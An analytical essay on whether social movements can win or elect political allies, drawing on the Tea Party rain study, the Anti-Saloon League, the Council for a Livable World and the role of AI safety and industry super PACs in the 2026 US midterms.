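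Conscription caused protest, protest helped to end conscription, and the end of conscription reduced protest. The correlation between protest and concessions could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which years the researcher included. Pettinicchio (2012), in *From the Government to the Streets*, found something similar over a longer period, using data on more than 800 disability organisations and more than 300 federal laws from 1961 to 2006. Movement activity and legislation affected each other, and the relationship fluctuated over time, so a single average for the 45 years would conceal much of that variation.

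Oliver and Myers, in *The Coevolution of Social Movements*, put the loop into two equations. Let *m* be what the movement does and *r* what the government (the "regime") does, with *t* marking the period:

*m*ₜ = *f*₁(*r*ₜ₋₁) and *r*ₜ = *f*₂(*m*ₜ₋₁)

The movement and the government each respond to the other's last action. Oliver and Myers suggest that political opportunity is best understood as *f*₂, the rule that turns protest into a government response. Opportunity is high if more protest brings more concessions, and low if it brings more repression. This definition is clearer than a list of favourable conditions, and it makes it easier to say what is distinctive about gaining an ally. A march changes the amount of protest, *m*, but leaves the rule alone. A movement that replaces a hostile minister with a friendly one changes *f*₂, so the same march will bring a different response next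 year.

Koopmans likewise argues that opportunities become visible only in how other actors respond to protest. He says nobody could have described the opportunities for civil disobedience in British India before Gandhi tried it. In his account, allies, news media, authorities and public opinion adapt by trial and error, as movements do, which he admits can make outcomes almost impossible to predict.

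He also points out that movements usually depend on the authorities far more than the authorities depend on them, which limits the objection to the mediation model. It is therefore often a fair approximation to treat institutions as fixed and look only at how movements respond. This is most reasonable for a new movement with few resources over a short period, and less so for the labour movement over fifty years or for one legislator in a marginal seat.

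Koopmans also warns that records of protest, like the fossil record, mostly preserve the movements that grew large or lasted. If gaining an early ally helps a movement survive, the movements that tried to find one and failed will be missing from the data, and making allies will look easier than it is.

### Research designs that help

Researchers who identify allies before the campaign begins guard against circularity and also reduce this problem. In the invented cities, they would see the 15-point gain where the movement started without an ally. But officials can anticipate a campaign. A mayor who sees tenants organising may announce her support before the first march, and a researcher would then count her as an ally from the start.

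Documents can sometimes settle the order of events. Amenta and colleagues say that a historian who credits a movement should be able to show that it changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of key representatives, or the speed or nature of implementation. Letters, testimony and memoirs can show this for a single law. They are less useful for studying insiders like those Banaszak studied, who had good reason not to write things down, and they can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

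Panel studies follow the same places for many years and compare each with its own past. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a city's long tradition of strong unions, but not of things that change at the same time as the movement. If rents double in one city, its residents may form tenants' groups, elect a friendly mayor and demand rent control within a year or two, and a panel study would have difficulty separating the effects of the rent increase, the groups and the mayor.

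A researcher who suspects that influence runs both ways can estimate both directions at once. Pettinicchio did this for protest, congressional hearings and laws, using three-stage least squares. The method requires something that affects protest without directly affecting laws, and something else that does the reverse. These are hard to find, because most of what leads people to protest also matters to legislators. If a researcher wrongly assumes that there is no direct effect, the estimates will be wrong, however much data there is.

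In a natural experiment, chance makes a movement stronger in some places than in others. Rain on the day of a planned rally can do this, as researchers found with the Tea Party in 2009. Since rain has nothing to do with local opinion, places with wet and dry rallies should otherwise be similar on average. Comparing them gives the total effect of a larger rally, but not how much of that effect came through allies. The comparison also provides little evidence about movements that don't rely on rallies, and it fails if the rain affected politics other than by changing the size of the rally.

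Close elections can help researchers estimate an ally's effect on policy. When an endorsed candidate barely wins or barely loses, the result is almost a matter of luck, so comparing later policy in places where such candidates won and lost shows what difference electing the ally made. The comparison doesn't show whether the movement made the candidate competitive. The winner may also differ from the loser in party, experience and much else, so the effect may not come from sympathy for the movement.

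Randomised contact offers the cleanest evidence on conversion and activation. Several advocacy groups have let researchers choose at random which legislators they approach, so any later difference between those legislators and the rest must come from the contact or from chance. But legislators talk to one another, so some of the effect may spread to those who weren't approached, which makes the contact look weaker. Without a record of legislators' earlier views, researchers also can't tell whether the contact changed their minds or prompted them to act on what they already believed. And these experiments cover only a few meetings, which are a small part of what a movement does.

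Researchers can multiply the results of these designs to estimate how much of a movement's effect came through allies. In the invented cities, the movement raised the share of allied mayors by 30 percentage points, and an ally raised the chance of a law by 40 points where there was a movement, so 12 points of the movement's effect came through allies. With real data, the two numbers would usually come from different studies, and multiplying them assumes that the officials a movement gains are as useful as allies in general. They may not be, as suggested by Merriam's endorsement of the Townsend Plan, which required little of him.

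## Can movements elect the officials they need?

Movements can elect some of the officials they need, but mostly in close races. The Tea Party, the best-measured American example, apparently shifted the vote in a congressional election by a point or two where its first rallies went well. That changes who wins only if the race was already nearly tied. A movement that wants more than a few allies therefore has to choose its races carefully or influence whom a party nominates.

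### Routes into office

The most direct way for a movement to elect a sympathetic official is to find the candidate itself. EMILY's List, founded in 1985, recruits and trains Democratic women who support abortion rights. It also collects donations for them early in the race, when a modest sum can make an unknown candidate look serious.

In a safe district, the dominant party's nominee almost always wins the general election, so a movement has to win that party's nomination. Few people help choose nominees, so a small organised group has more influence. In May 2010, Tea Party activists at Utah's Republican convention helped keep Senator Bob Bennett, a three-term conservative, off the primary ballot.

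Endorsements and pledges require fewer resources. Since 1986 Americans for Tax Reform has asked candidates to promise in writing to oppose any increase in income taxes, and by 2012 nearly every Republican in Congress had signed. But like Merriam's endorsement of the Townsend Plan, a signature is weak evidence of influence, and a pledge works only if there is a credible threat of punishment for breaking it.

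Movements can also give money, as AI safety groups did in the 2026 US midterms, or bring supporters to the polls. Common Dreams' *Protests and Elections* describes a 2021 study by John Holbein, Kei Kawashima-Ginsberg and Tova Wang of protests between 2017 and 2020. Counties with larger and more frequent protests tended to have higher registration and turnout among young voters, voters of colour and Democrats. But counties with many angry Democrats might have had more protests and higher registration and turnout even if the protests had no effect on voting.

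McAdam and Tarrow complained in *Ballots and Barricades* (2010) that scholars of movements and scholars of elections had largely ignored each other. They set out several mechanisms that link movements to elections. Movements invent tactics that election campaigns copy, and they join electoral coalitions or, in extreme cases, become parties. They mobilise "proactively" when a coming election gives them an opening and "reactively" when they protest against a result. They can also polarise a party from within, which can cost them allies. In Delaware in 2010, Tea Party supporters helped Christine O'Donnell beat Mike Castle for the Republican Senate nomination. Castle was a moderate congressman who had been the favourite to win the seat, and O'Donnell lost the general election by about 17 points.

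A movement that keeps up this work for decades may become a lasting bloc within a party. Daniel Schlozman, in *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), calls such a movement an anchor. The party relies on its votes, money and networks, and in return the movement influences the party's long-term direction. Organised labour became an anchor of the Democrats from the 1930s, and the Christian Right became one of the Republicans from the late 1970s. The Populists of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War did not become anchors. In Schlozman's account, party leaders accept the alliance only if they think it will help them build a majority, so they must expect the movement to bring in more support than it drives away. In 1936, for example, the United Mine Workers gave nearly half a million dollars towards Roosevelt's re-election and the Democrats' campaign.

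A movement that anchors a party can shape its choice of hundreds of candidates without fighting each race separately. But the movement cannot make the party need it, and the alliance has drawbacks. According to *The Ballot and the Street*, a study of protest in autocracies, entering elections compels a movement to compromise its demands and independence. The movement also risks capture by a party that takes its support for granted.

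### Rain and the Tea Party

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain as a natural experiment to measure how a movement's rallies affect an election.

The Tea Party was a conservative and libertarian movement that formed in early 2009, after the federal government spent heavily on bank rescues and economic stimulus. It held its first large national protest on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income tax returns. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties. Organisers chose the date for its symbolism and could not reschedule a rally to avoid rain.

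Madestam and colleagues compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. They compared counties with a similar chance of rain in April, since some places are wetter than others. They also controlled for earlier election results, income, race and unemployment. The wet and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008. Rain cut attendance roughly in half.

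| Outcome | Difference where the rally day was dry |
| --- | --- |
| Local Tea Party organisers, 2010 | About 13% more |
| Attendance at the next year's rally | Roughly double |
| Residents who strongly supported the Tea Party, October 2010 | 6 percentage points more (average 12%) |
| Republican share of the 2010 House vote | 1.6 points higher by county, 1.9 by district |
| Conservative rating of House members' votes, 2010 | 3 to 4 points higher, out of 100 |
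| Chance that a Democratic incumbent retired before the 2010 election | 9 points higher |
| Chance that a Republican incumbent retired | No clear difference |

Dry counties cast more Republican votes but not clearly fewer Democratic ones, which suggests that the rallies mainly raised Republican turnout. Each additional protester was associated with about 12 additional Republican votes. If that ratio held everywhere, the rallies would have produced between 3.2 and 5.8 million votes, or very roughly a tenth of all the votes Republican House candidates received in 2010. This total is much less reliable than the estimates by county and district. Madestam and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and list several reasons to doubt it.

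Madestam and colleagues favour the explanation that one afternoon of rallies still mattered eighteen months later because strangers met there, founded local groups and kept recruiting. They prefer this to the theory that a big protest informs politicians about what people in the district already think, because differences in turnout caused by the weather carried no such information. The effect on incumbents' votes also showed no sign of fading as incumbents learned more about their districts.

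The study found signs that rallies both replaced officials and put pressure on those already in office. The conservative rating comes from the American Conservative Union, which scored 24 House votes in 2010, so four points is about one extra conservative vote. The average Democrat and the average Republican were about 85 points apart, so a dry rally moved sitting members about a twentieth of the distance between the parties. Retirements opened some seats without anyone having to beat an incumbent, but the estimated effect on retirement is imprecise. Only about 12 of the 256 Democrats in the analysis retired, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 3 to 16 percentage points. The study also counted votes for Republicans in general rather than for Tea Party allies, and some of the extra votes must have gone to Republicans who cared little for the movement.

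The design assumes that rain affected later politics only through the rallies. The estimate of 12 votes per protester rests on a stronger assumption, that rain mattered only by changing how many people came. Madestam and colleagues concede that rain may also have made those who did come less enthusiastic, or kept reporters away. In that case the estimate is too high, although the rallies still had an effect.

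Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, is sceptical of all studies that use weather this way. Mellon drew on 289 studies to identify 194 possible violations of the assumption, and calculated that other effects of weather could plausibly be large enough to overturn many published results. This objection is weaker against the Tea Party study than against most. Weather can change harvests or moods, but once the researchers have allowed for how wet the county usually is, it is difficult to see how rain on one Wednesday would alter a vote in November of the following year, except through the protests.

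A bigger worry is that rain and political trends are both regional. If it rained over an area that was already drifting towards the Democrats, the drift would look like an effect of the rain. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) reports simulations in which this problem led standard tests to find a non-existent effect up to 99% of the time. Madestam and colleagues checked for it by repeating their analysis with the rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected the Tea Party rallies. About 9% of those days produced an apparent effect on the Republican vote share larger than the real one, in either direction. For all the outcomes combined, only 3% did. So it is fairly safe to conclude that the rallies strengthened the movement and its politics, but less safe to rely on the exact number of votes.

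### Is the Tea Party typical?

In *The Impact of Protest on Elections in the United States*, Gillion and Soule (2018) examined House elections from 1960 to 1990. They scored local protests by ideology and by "salience", which rose if a protest was large, had an organisation behind it, drew police, or led to damage, injury or death. Liberal protests were associated with a larger Democratic vote share, and conservative protests with a larger Republican one.

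Stanford Graduate School of Business's *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) reports that a wave of liberal protest raised the Democrat's vote by 2% on average and lowered the Republican's by 6%. A conservative wave lowered the Democrat's vote by 2% and raised the Republican's by 6%. These figures are a rough guide, because in a two-party vote one side's gain should equal the other's loss.

Gillion and Soule's finding about candidates is more relevant to making allies. As liberal protest intensified, the chance that a strong Democratic challenger, such as someone who had already held elected office, would enter the race rose from 20% to 50%. They think protest shows ambitious politicians where an incumbent is vulnerable. After 40 protests in his Illinois district in 1968, the liberal Abner Mikva beat the sitting Democrat in that year's primary and then the Republican in the general election.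 If they are right, a movement can improve the choice of candidates without recruiting anyone. Conservative protests did not have the same effect on Republican challengers.

Unlike the rain study, this was not a natural experiment, so a new grievance could have produced the protest, the challenger and the votes together. Protest also responds to which party holds the presidency and can help the other party organise, according to the political scientist Michael Heaney, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Protests Change Parties and Elections*. The president's party usually loses House seats at midterm elections anyway, so protest and opposition gains would tend to appear together even if the protest had changed no votes.

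The most systematic recent study, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), examined 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration, climate and race. It tracked internet activity, opinion surveys, election results and legislators' behaviour before and after each wave began, and compared places with more and less protest. The protests set off much online activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else. The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which raised support for the Democratic Party and led to more legislative activity on race.

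Size does not explain the exception. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), counted more than four million participants in the Women's March of January 2017. That was more than in the Floyd protests, yet the march had no consistent effect on political attitudes or behaviour. The comparison between counties would miss any effect that spread evenly across the country through television or social media. Before-and-after comparisons are also better at detecting sudden changes than slow ones, and the Tea Party's influence depended on local groups that grew for a year and a half. Even so, researchers tend to study famous movements, and Gethin and Pons included less famous ones. *Do Protests Work?*, a review of the most rigorous studies, reached a similar position, expressing 90% confidence that protests work in certain contexts but uncertainty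 about how far the results generalise. The Tea Party is probably near the upper end of what a few large rallies can do in an election.

### Changing the official or changing the official's mind

A movement with money and volunteers can try to defeat an unhelpful official, or threaten to do so to make the official more helpful. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) tested whether such threats work. If politicians fear losing, those in a weak position should move towards the centre, while those with a comfortable lead can vote as they please, and voters "affect" policy. If politicians do what they always wanted once in office, voters only "elect" policy by choosing between them.

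The test uses House elections between 1946 and 1995 that were so close that luck largely decided the winner. The winning party then has the advantages of incumbency at the next election, so chance makes a party stronger in some districts and weaker in others. Researchers can then see how the next representative votes.

They measured votes with the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, which run from 0 to 100. In 915 races where the Democrat received between 48% and 52% of the vote, the calculation went as follows:

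- After a narrow Democratic win, the representative elected at the *next* election scored 21.2 points higher than after a narrow Republican win.
- A narrow Democratic win raised the party's chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points.
- Democrats who barely won scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans who barely won.
- Changing who held the seat therefore accounts for 0.48 × 47.6, or about 22.8 points.

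This is slightly more than the total of 21.2, so electoral pressure explains none of that total. Strong candidates voted no differently from weak ones of the same party. The result held in each period examined and with several other ways of scoring votes. Districts on either side of the 50% line also had similar scores before the close election, as they should if luck decided it.

Taken alone, the study is strong evidence for replacing officials rather than pressuring them. A movement gains almost 50 points by swapping one party's representative for the other's, and nothing measurable by making the incumbent nervous. But the incumbents in the Tea Party study did shift. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues tested pressure from the other party in a general election, whereas a Republican in 2010 had more reason to fear activists in his own primary. Lee and colleagues took each party's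 nominees as given and noted that primaries might matter more. *How Do Voters Matter?* reached a different conclusion about general elections as well. It used the redrawing of congressional districts in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and found that adding Democratic voters to a district moved its representative's votes to the left, even apart from any change in who held the seat.

If both strategies can work, the choice depends largely on how close the race is. Suppose a campaign can either add two points to a friendly challenger's vote share or move the incumbent four points on the conservative scale, each roughly the effect of a Tea Party rally held in dry weather. Suppose also that forecasts of a district's vote typically miss by about five points. In an even race, two extra points raise the challenger's chance of winning from 50% to about 66%. Because the parties are 85 points apart on the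 conservative scale, this shifts the seat by about 13 points on average, three times as much as pressuring the incumbent. A challenger who expects only 35% of the vote still has less than a 1% chance of winning after the campaign, so the same effort shifts the seat by less than half a point on average. Most House seats are closer to the second case, so in most districts pressure, or a primary challenge, is the better use of effort.

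The calculation assumes that the challenger's party supports the cause. On a new issue, or one that divides both parties, replacing a Democrat with a Republican may gain nothing. The voting scores also average many subjects, so a politician who would never move towards the centre overall may still give way on one bill that matters intensely to a small group of voters. The Anti-Saloon League depended on politicians giving way like this.

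### The Anti-Saloon League

The League began in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 and became national two years later. It worked through Protestant churches, and its only aim was to abolish the alcohol trade. It would support a Republican or a Democrat, even one who drank, as long as he voted "dry". Its chief strategist, Wayne Wheeler, saw that a minority can decide a close election if its members are willing to switch parties together.

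According to Daniel Okrent's history *Last Call* (2010), by 1903 the Anti-Saloon League had targeted 70 sitting members of the Ohio legislature, nearly half the total, and defeated all of them. In 1905 it campaigned against the Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened a bill that would let local areas vote to ban saloons. Herrick had won by almost 114,000 votes in 1903, but he lost by about 43,000 to a dry Democrat, John Pattison, even though Republicans won the other statewide offices.

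Those other Republicans are a useful comparison because they faced the same voters on the same day. Something specific to Herrick cost him the election. The League's campaign is the obvious explanation, though Democrats also tied him to George Cox, the unpopular Republican boss of Cincinnati. The record against legislators is harder to interpret, because a sensible organisation picks vulnerable targets and some of the 70 would have lost anyway.

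In December 1914 the House of Representatives voted 197–190 for a prohibition amendment, far short of the two-thirds it needed. The Anti-Saloon League then worked hard on the congressional elections of 1916. In December 1917 the House approved the amendment by 282 to 128, after the Senate had passed its version by 65 to 20. Support in the House rose from 51% to 69% of votes cast in three years, and the states completed ratification in January 1919.

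Many of the dry winners in 1916 would probably have won without the League. By the end of that year 23 of the 48 states had adopted prohibition, and a congressman from one of them could see what his voters wanted without the League's help. But the League had also campaigned for those state laws, so it had helped shape public opinion. The federal income tax, introduced in 1913, had also made the government less dependent on taxing drink. After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, dries could present brewing as a waste of grain and brewers as friends of Germany. This came too late to affect the November 1916 elections, but it may have influenced how some of the winners voted a year later.

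The totals for 1914 and 1917 do not show how many of the additional votes came from new members and how many from old ones who had changed sides. The League did not much care, because each defeat of a wet politician also warned the rest. Senator Warren Harding of Ohio drank whisky but voted for the amendment. Politicians like him supplied the votes for Prohibition without sharing the League's beliefs, and they probably would not have done so without the threat of defeat.

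### The Council for a Livable World

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, had no large base of churchgoers to draw on. In late 1961 he began touring universities with a speech called *Are We on the Road to War?*, in which he asked supporters of arms control to give 2% of their income to political work. The organisation he founded in 1962, soon renamed the Council for a Livable World, concentrated on the Senate because treaties need the consent of two-thirds of senators, and because a Senate campaign costs far less in South Dakota than in New York, though each state elects two senators.

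One of the Council's first candidates was George McGovern, a Democrat and former congressman running for the Senate in South Dakota. Its supporters gave him about $20,000, a substantial sum in a small state, and he won by 597 votes out of some 254,000. The money may well have decided the race, but with so small a margin, many other things could have too. For example, the sitting Republican senator died that June, which left McGovern facing an appointed replacement.

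McGovern would certainly have agreed with the Council anyway. It chose him for his views and did nothing to create them, so this is a clear case of replacement. He soon became a champion, proposing in 1963 to cut about $5 billion from the defence budget, a risky position for a new senator from a conservative state.

McGovern's seat mattered less to the Council's first major cause, the treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Senate approved it in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, so it would have passed without him. Six years later, an amendment to stop the Safeguard missile defence system failed on a 50–50 tie. McGovern voted for it, and one more ally would have carried it. Donors in 1962 could not have known which votes would be close.

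The Council's later record of backing winners is weak evidence that it influenced elections. A group that endorses friendly candidates will have many friends in the Senate after a good year for their party, whether or not its donations changed any results. The Council could help a friend win, but it could not threaten an opponent with the loss of thousands of votes, which was the League's main means of pressure, because its donors lived mostly outside the states where it spent their money.

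## What happened when AI safety groups tried to elect champions?

AI safety advocates, who want governments to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, tried both helping allies and threatening opponents in the 2026 US midterm elections. Their preferred champion lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. In November, most of the Democrats they supported won, and every candidate they had targeted for defeat lost. But Democrats won almost everywhere that day, so the advocates' spending may have changed few results or none.

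### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

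Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads its Republican arm. Its affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile of the network.

Two smaller groups concentrated on defeating candidates. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) calls them populists because they object less to AI than to the companies that control it, and want to make those companies' money a liability for any politician who takes it. One group, Guardrails Alliance, draws on AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads the other, Tomorrow Together, with Karthik Ganapathy.

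Much of the money on the safety side came from an AI company and its staff. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, gave $40 million to Public First Action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gift on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, since a large gift for other work can free other donations for campaigns. Citation Needed reports that some critics think Anthropic is pushing for policies that would benefit it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of the same industry, both buying influence over their own regulation.

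This weakens the comparison with social movements. Amenta and colleagues' definition of a movement organisation excludes Public First, just as it excludes the US Chamber of Commerce. The Anti-Saloon League relied on churchgoers' votes, whereas Public First relies on money. If it elects champions, that will show what rich donors can do when they share some of a movement's aims, not what ordinary citizens can do by organising. Guardrails Alliance is a somewhat better comparison, because unions have members who vote.

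### The primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who used to work in the tech industry, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. He had steered this contested bill into law, so he was already a champion when he ran in 2026 for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes the district as overwhelmingly Democratic, so the primary would effectively choose the new member. Bores's opponents included fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, former Republican lawyer George Conway, and President Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg.

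Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores because of his record on AI. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that groups linked to Anthropic then came to his defence. By early June the advertising was hard to avoid. Fortune (2026) noted that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. In the hostile one, Leading the Future's Democratic arm claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In one of the two friendly ones, a robotic voice played the super PAC trying to destroy him.

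Estimates of the spending in Bores's favour differ mainly because they cover different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's share at roughly $13 million, and Stan puts it at about $15 million. Sledge's figures support the lower number, since the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores and subtracting the money spent attacking him leaves about $13 million. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives $19.26 million, but this includes allied PACs.

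On 23 June Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%, although AI groups had spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. Lasher had the advantage of endorsements from Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, both of whom he had worked for, and from many of the district's influential Democratic clubs. Bloomberg's super PAC had also spent about $4.3 million on Lasher by early June, according to AI Directory.

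The attacks may even have helped Bores. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), the news article that AInauten summarised, says his popularity surged after the super PAC targeted him. In a crowded field, attacks can make an obscure candidate well known and attract donors. But Bores would have won if just over 2% of voters had switched to him from Lasher, and $8.1 million of hostile advertising could well have moved that many the other way. We can't tell from one race which effect was larger.

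### Did the advocates lose a champion or gain a convert?

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He already supported the bill before the super PACs arrived, so they did not convert him. The fight over Bores may have prompted him to campaign on the issue by making AI so prominent that every serious candidate needed a position on it. Checking this would require knowing how much Lasher had said about AI before Leading the Future began its attacks.

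The advocates did lose a champion. Bores would have arrived in Congress knowing how to draft an AI law and get it past the industry's lobbyists, and with a reputation that depended on doing so again. Lasher has many other interests and owes his seat mainly to people who care about other things. Co-sponsoring a colleague's bill usually requires little of a legislator, so it is weak evidence that he will make sacrifices for the cause.

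Even so, the advocates had much less at stake than the spending suggests, because both front-runners agreed with them. At best, Public First's $13 million or more would have bought the difference between a champion and a probable ally. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman whom Newsweek's scorecard of AI records rates as an AI "booster", and he lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat whom the network supported. Public First thus spent over 20 times as much on a contest between two sympathetic Democrats as on attacking an opponent in a swing seat. It may have had other reasons to spend so much on Bores. One good champion can be worth several ordinary votes in Congress, and if the network had abandoned him, other legislators would have learned not to expect its help.

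### The results in November

Democrats took control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. The network had supported candidates from both parties, in the hope that neither would come to see AI safety as the other's issue. As Gage reports, its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost:

| Candidate | Party | Race | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
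| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado 8th District | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7th District | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7th District | Won |
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California 11th District | Won |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska Senate | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35th District | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2nd District | Lost |
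| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25th District | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9th District | Lost |

Wiener's win matters most for the question of champions. As a state senator he wrote California's best-known AI safety bills, much as Bores had done in Albany. But like George McGovern in 1962, he held his views before the group helped him. He also ran in San Francisco, which reliably elects Democrats, so the money could have affected only which Democrat won.

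Some of the other results are poor measures of the effect of Public First's money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the network's spending on Marques ($960,000) and Ricketts ($263,000) as help in their primaries, which both men won. Their November results depended on different voters and opponents.

Leading the Future did worse. By Gage's count, it backed a candidate in three competitive general elections and lost all three. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham had filled her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in July. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran ads presenting her as the AI industry's candidate, so its support may have lost Graham votes. The super PAC did better in Florida's 25th District, where it supported Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat who beat Public First's candidate.

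Among the populist groups, all six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's targets in the general election. That makes ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom commentators count twice when they report the record as "11 for 11". Nine were Republicans, and the tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

### How much the groups spent

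Published totals range from about $50 million to more than $180 million, mostly because they cover different dates and use different definitions. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives one of the lower totals.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, published 29 September | Campaign Legal Center |
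| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |
| $50 million | Spending on candidates by pro-AI groups ($29 million) and AI-sceptic groups ($21 million), published 30 October | Rouhandeh |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, published 5 November | Stan |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November | Gage |

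The largest total counts donations, some of which the groups kept or spent on other things. Leading the Future alone finished with more than $20 million in the bank. Stan's and Gage's totals are close enough that the difference probably comes from which groups each tracker includes.

Rouhandeh's total for the sceptics is harder to reconcile with the others, because it is less than half of the $44.4 million that Gage reports for the safety and populist groups a week later. But Rouhandeh says that only two candidates had received more than $1 million in support from sceptical groups, and Bores is not one of them. His count must therefore leave out the New York primary, and adding $19 million for Bores accounts for most of the difference.

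Gage's figures give the best comparison of the two sides' spending because they cover the whole campaign up to the election. The safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million on candidates and the industry's side spent $27.9 million, contrary to the usual picture of a movement outspent by a rich industry. All of these totals predate the post-election reports that committees owed the Federal Election Commission on 3 December, and none fully includes money that passed through nonprofits.

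### Did the money change who won?

A group's win rate depends heavily on which races it chooses. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI super PACs, boasted of winning about 92% of its races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) separates those races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won 74 out of 74 where its candidate was the favourite and 10 out of 18 where the race was close, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost. Public First's record of ten wins in 17 races needs the same breakdown before anyone can use it as evidence of influence.

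Public First supported candidates from both parties, so its record is a rough test of whether its money was the main influence on results. If it had been, the group's Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. Instead, the results followed party, as they did in races where the group spent nothing. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats by Gage's count. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes the result as the party's best since Watergate by some measures. The money might still have added a point or two to each candidate's vote without changing who won.

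The wave could also explain the populists' perfect record. Suppose it gave each of the nine Republican targets a 90% chance of losing, with or without the groups' ads. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time. Results in a wave tend to go the same way, so the true chance is higher. A good year for Democrats does not explain why Gomez, a Democratic congressman, lost, but that is only one race, and local reasons could account for it.

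Husted's defeat shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one group's money. AI sceptics spent more against him than against any other candidate. But he also had more than $64 million of crypto money on his side, nearly as much as AI super PACs spent on all races nationwide. He still lost to Sherrod Brown, a well-known former senator. Given how much support Husted had, it would be rash to assume that the sceptics' much smaller spending caused his defeat.

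Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were "boosters". But most Republicans in Congress may be boosters too. The average Republican scored 3.64 out of 5 on data centres, where 5 means strongest support. To show that being a booster hurt candidates, Newsweek would need evidence that boosters lost more often than other Republicans in equally competitive seats.

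Voters clearly disliked data centres. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota. The measures included bans, temporary halts and limits on particular projects. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, voted to put a ban in its city charter. These votes are better evidence about public opinion than any congressional race, because voters answered a direct question about data centres without also having to choose a party.

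But someone may vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or land use and have no opinion about whether rules are needed to prevent an AI catastrophe. The votes also show that hostility to the industry was common before any super PAC's ads could have caused it. As in the earlier example of the invented cities, public opinion could have produced both the candidates' promises and their victories.

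Poll results on how much AI mattered to voters vary widely with the question asked. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when a New York Times/Siena poll asked people to name their single most important issue, fewer than 0.5% named either one (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). Both results can be true, because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters cited other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. Although they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit if AI had decided the election, they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

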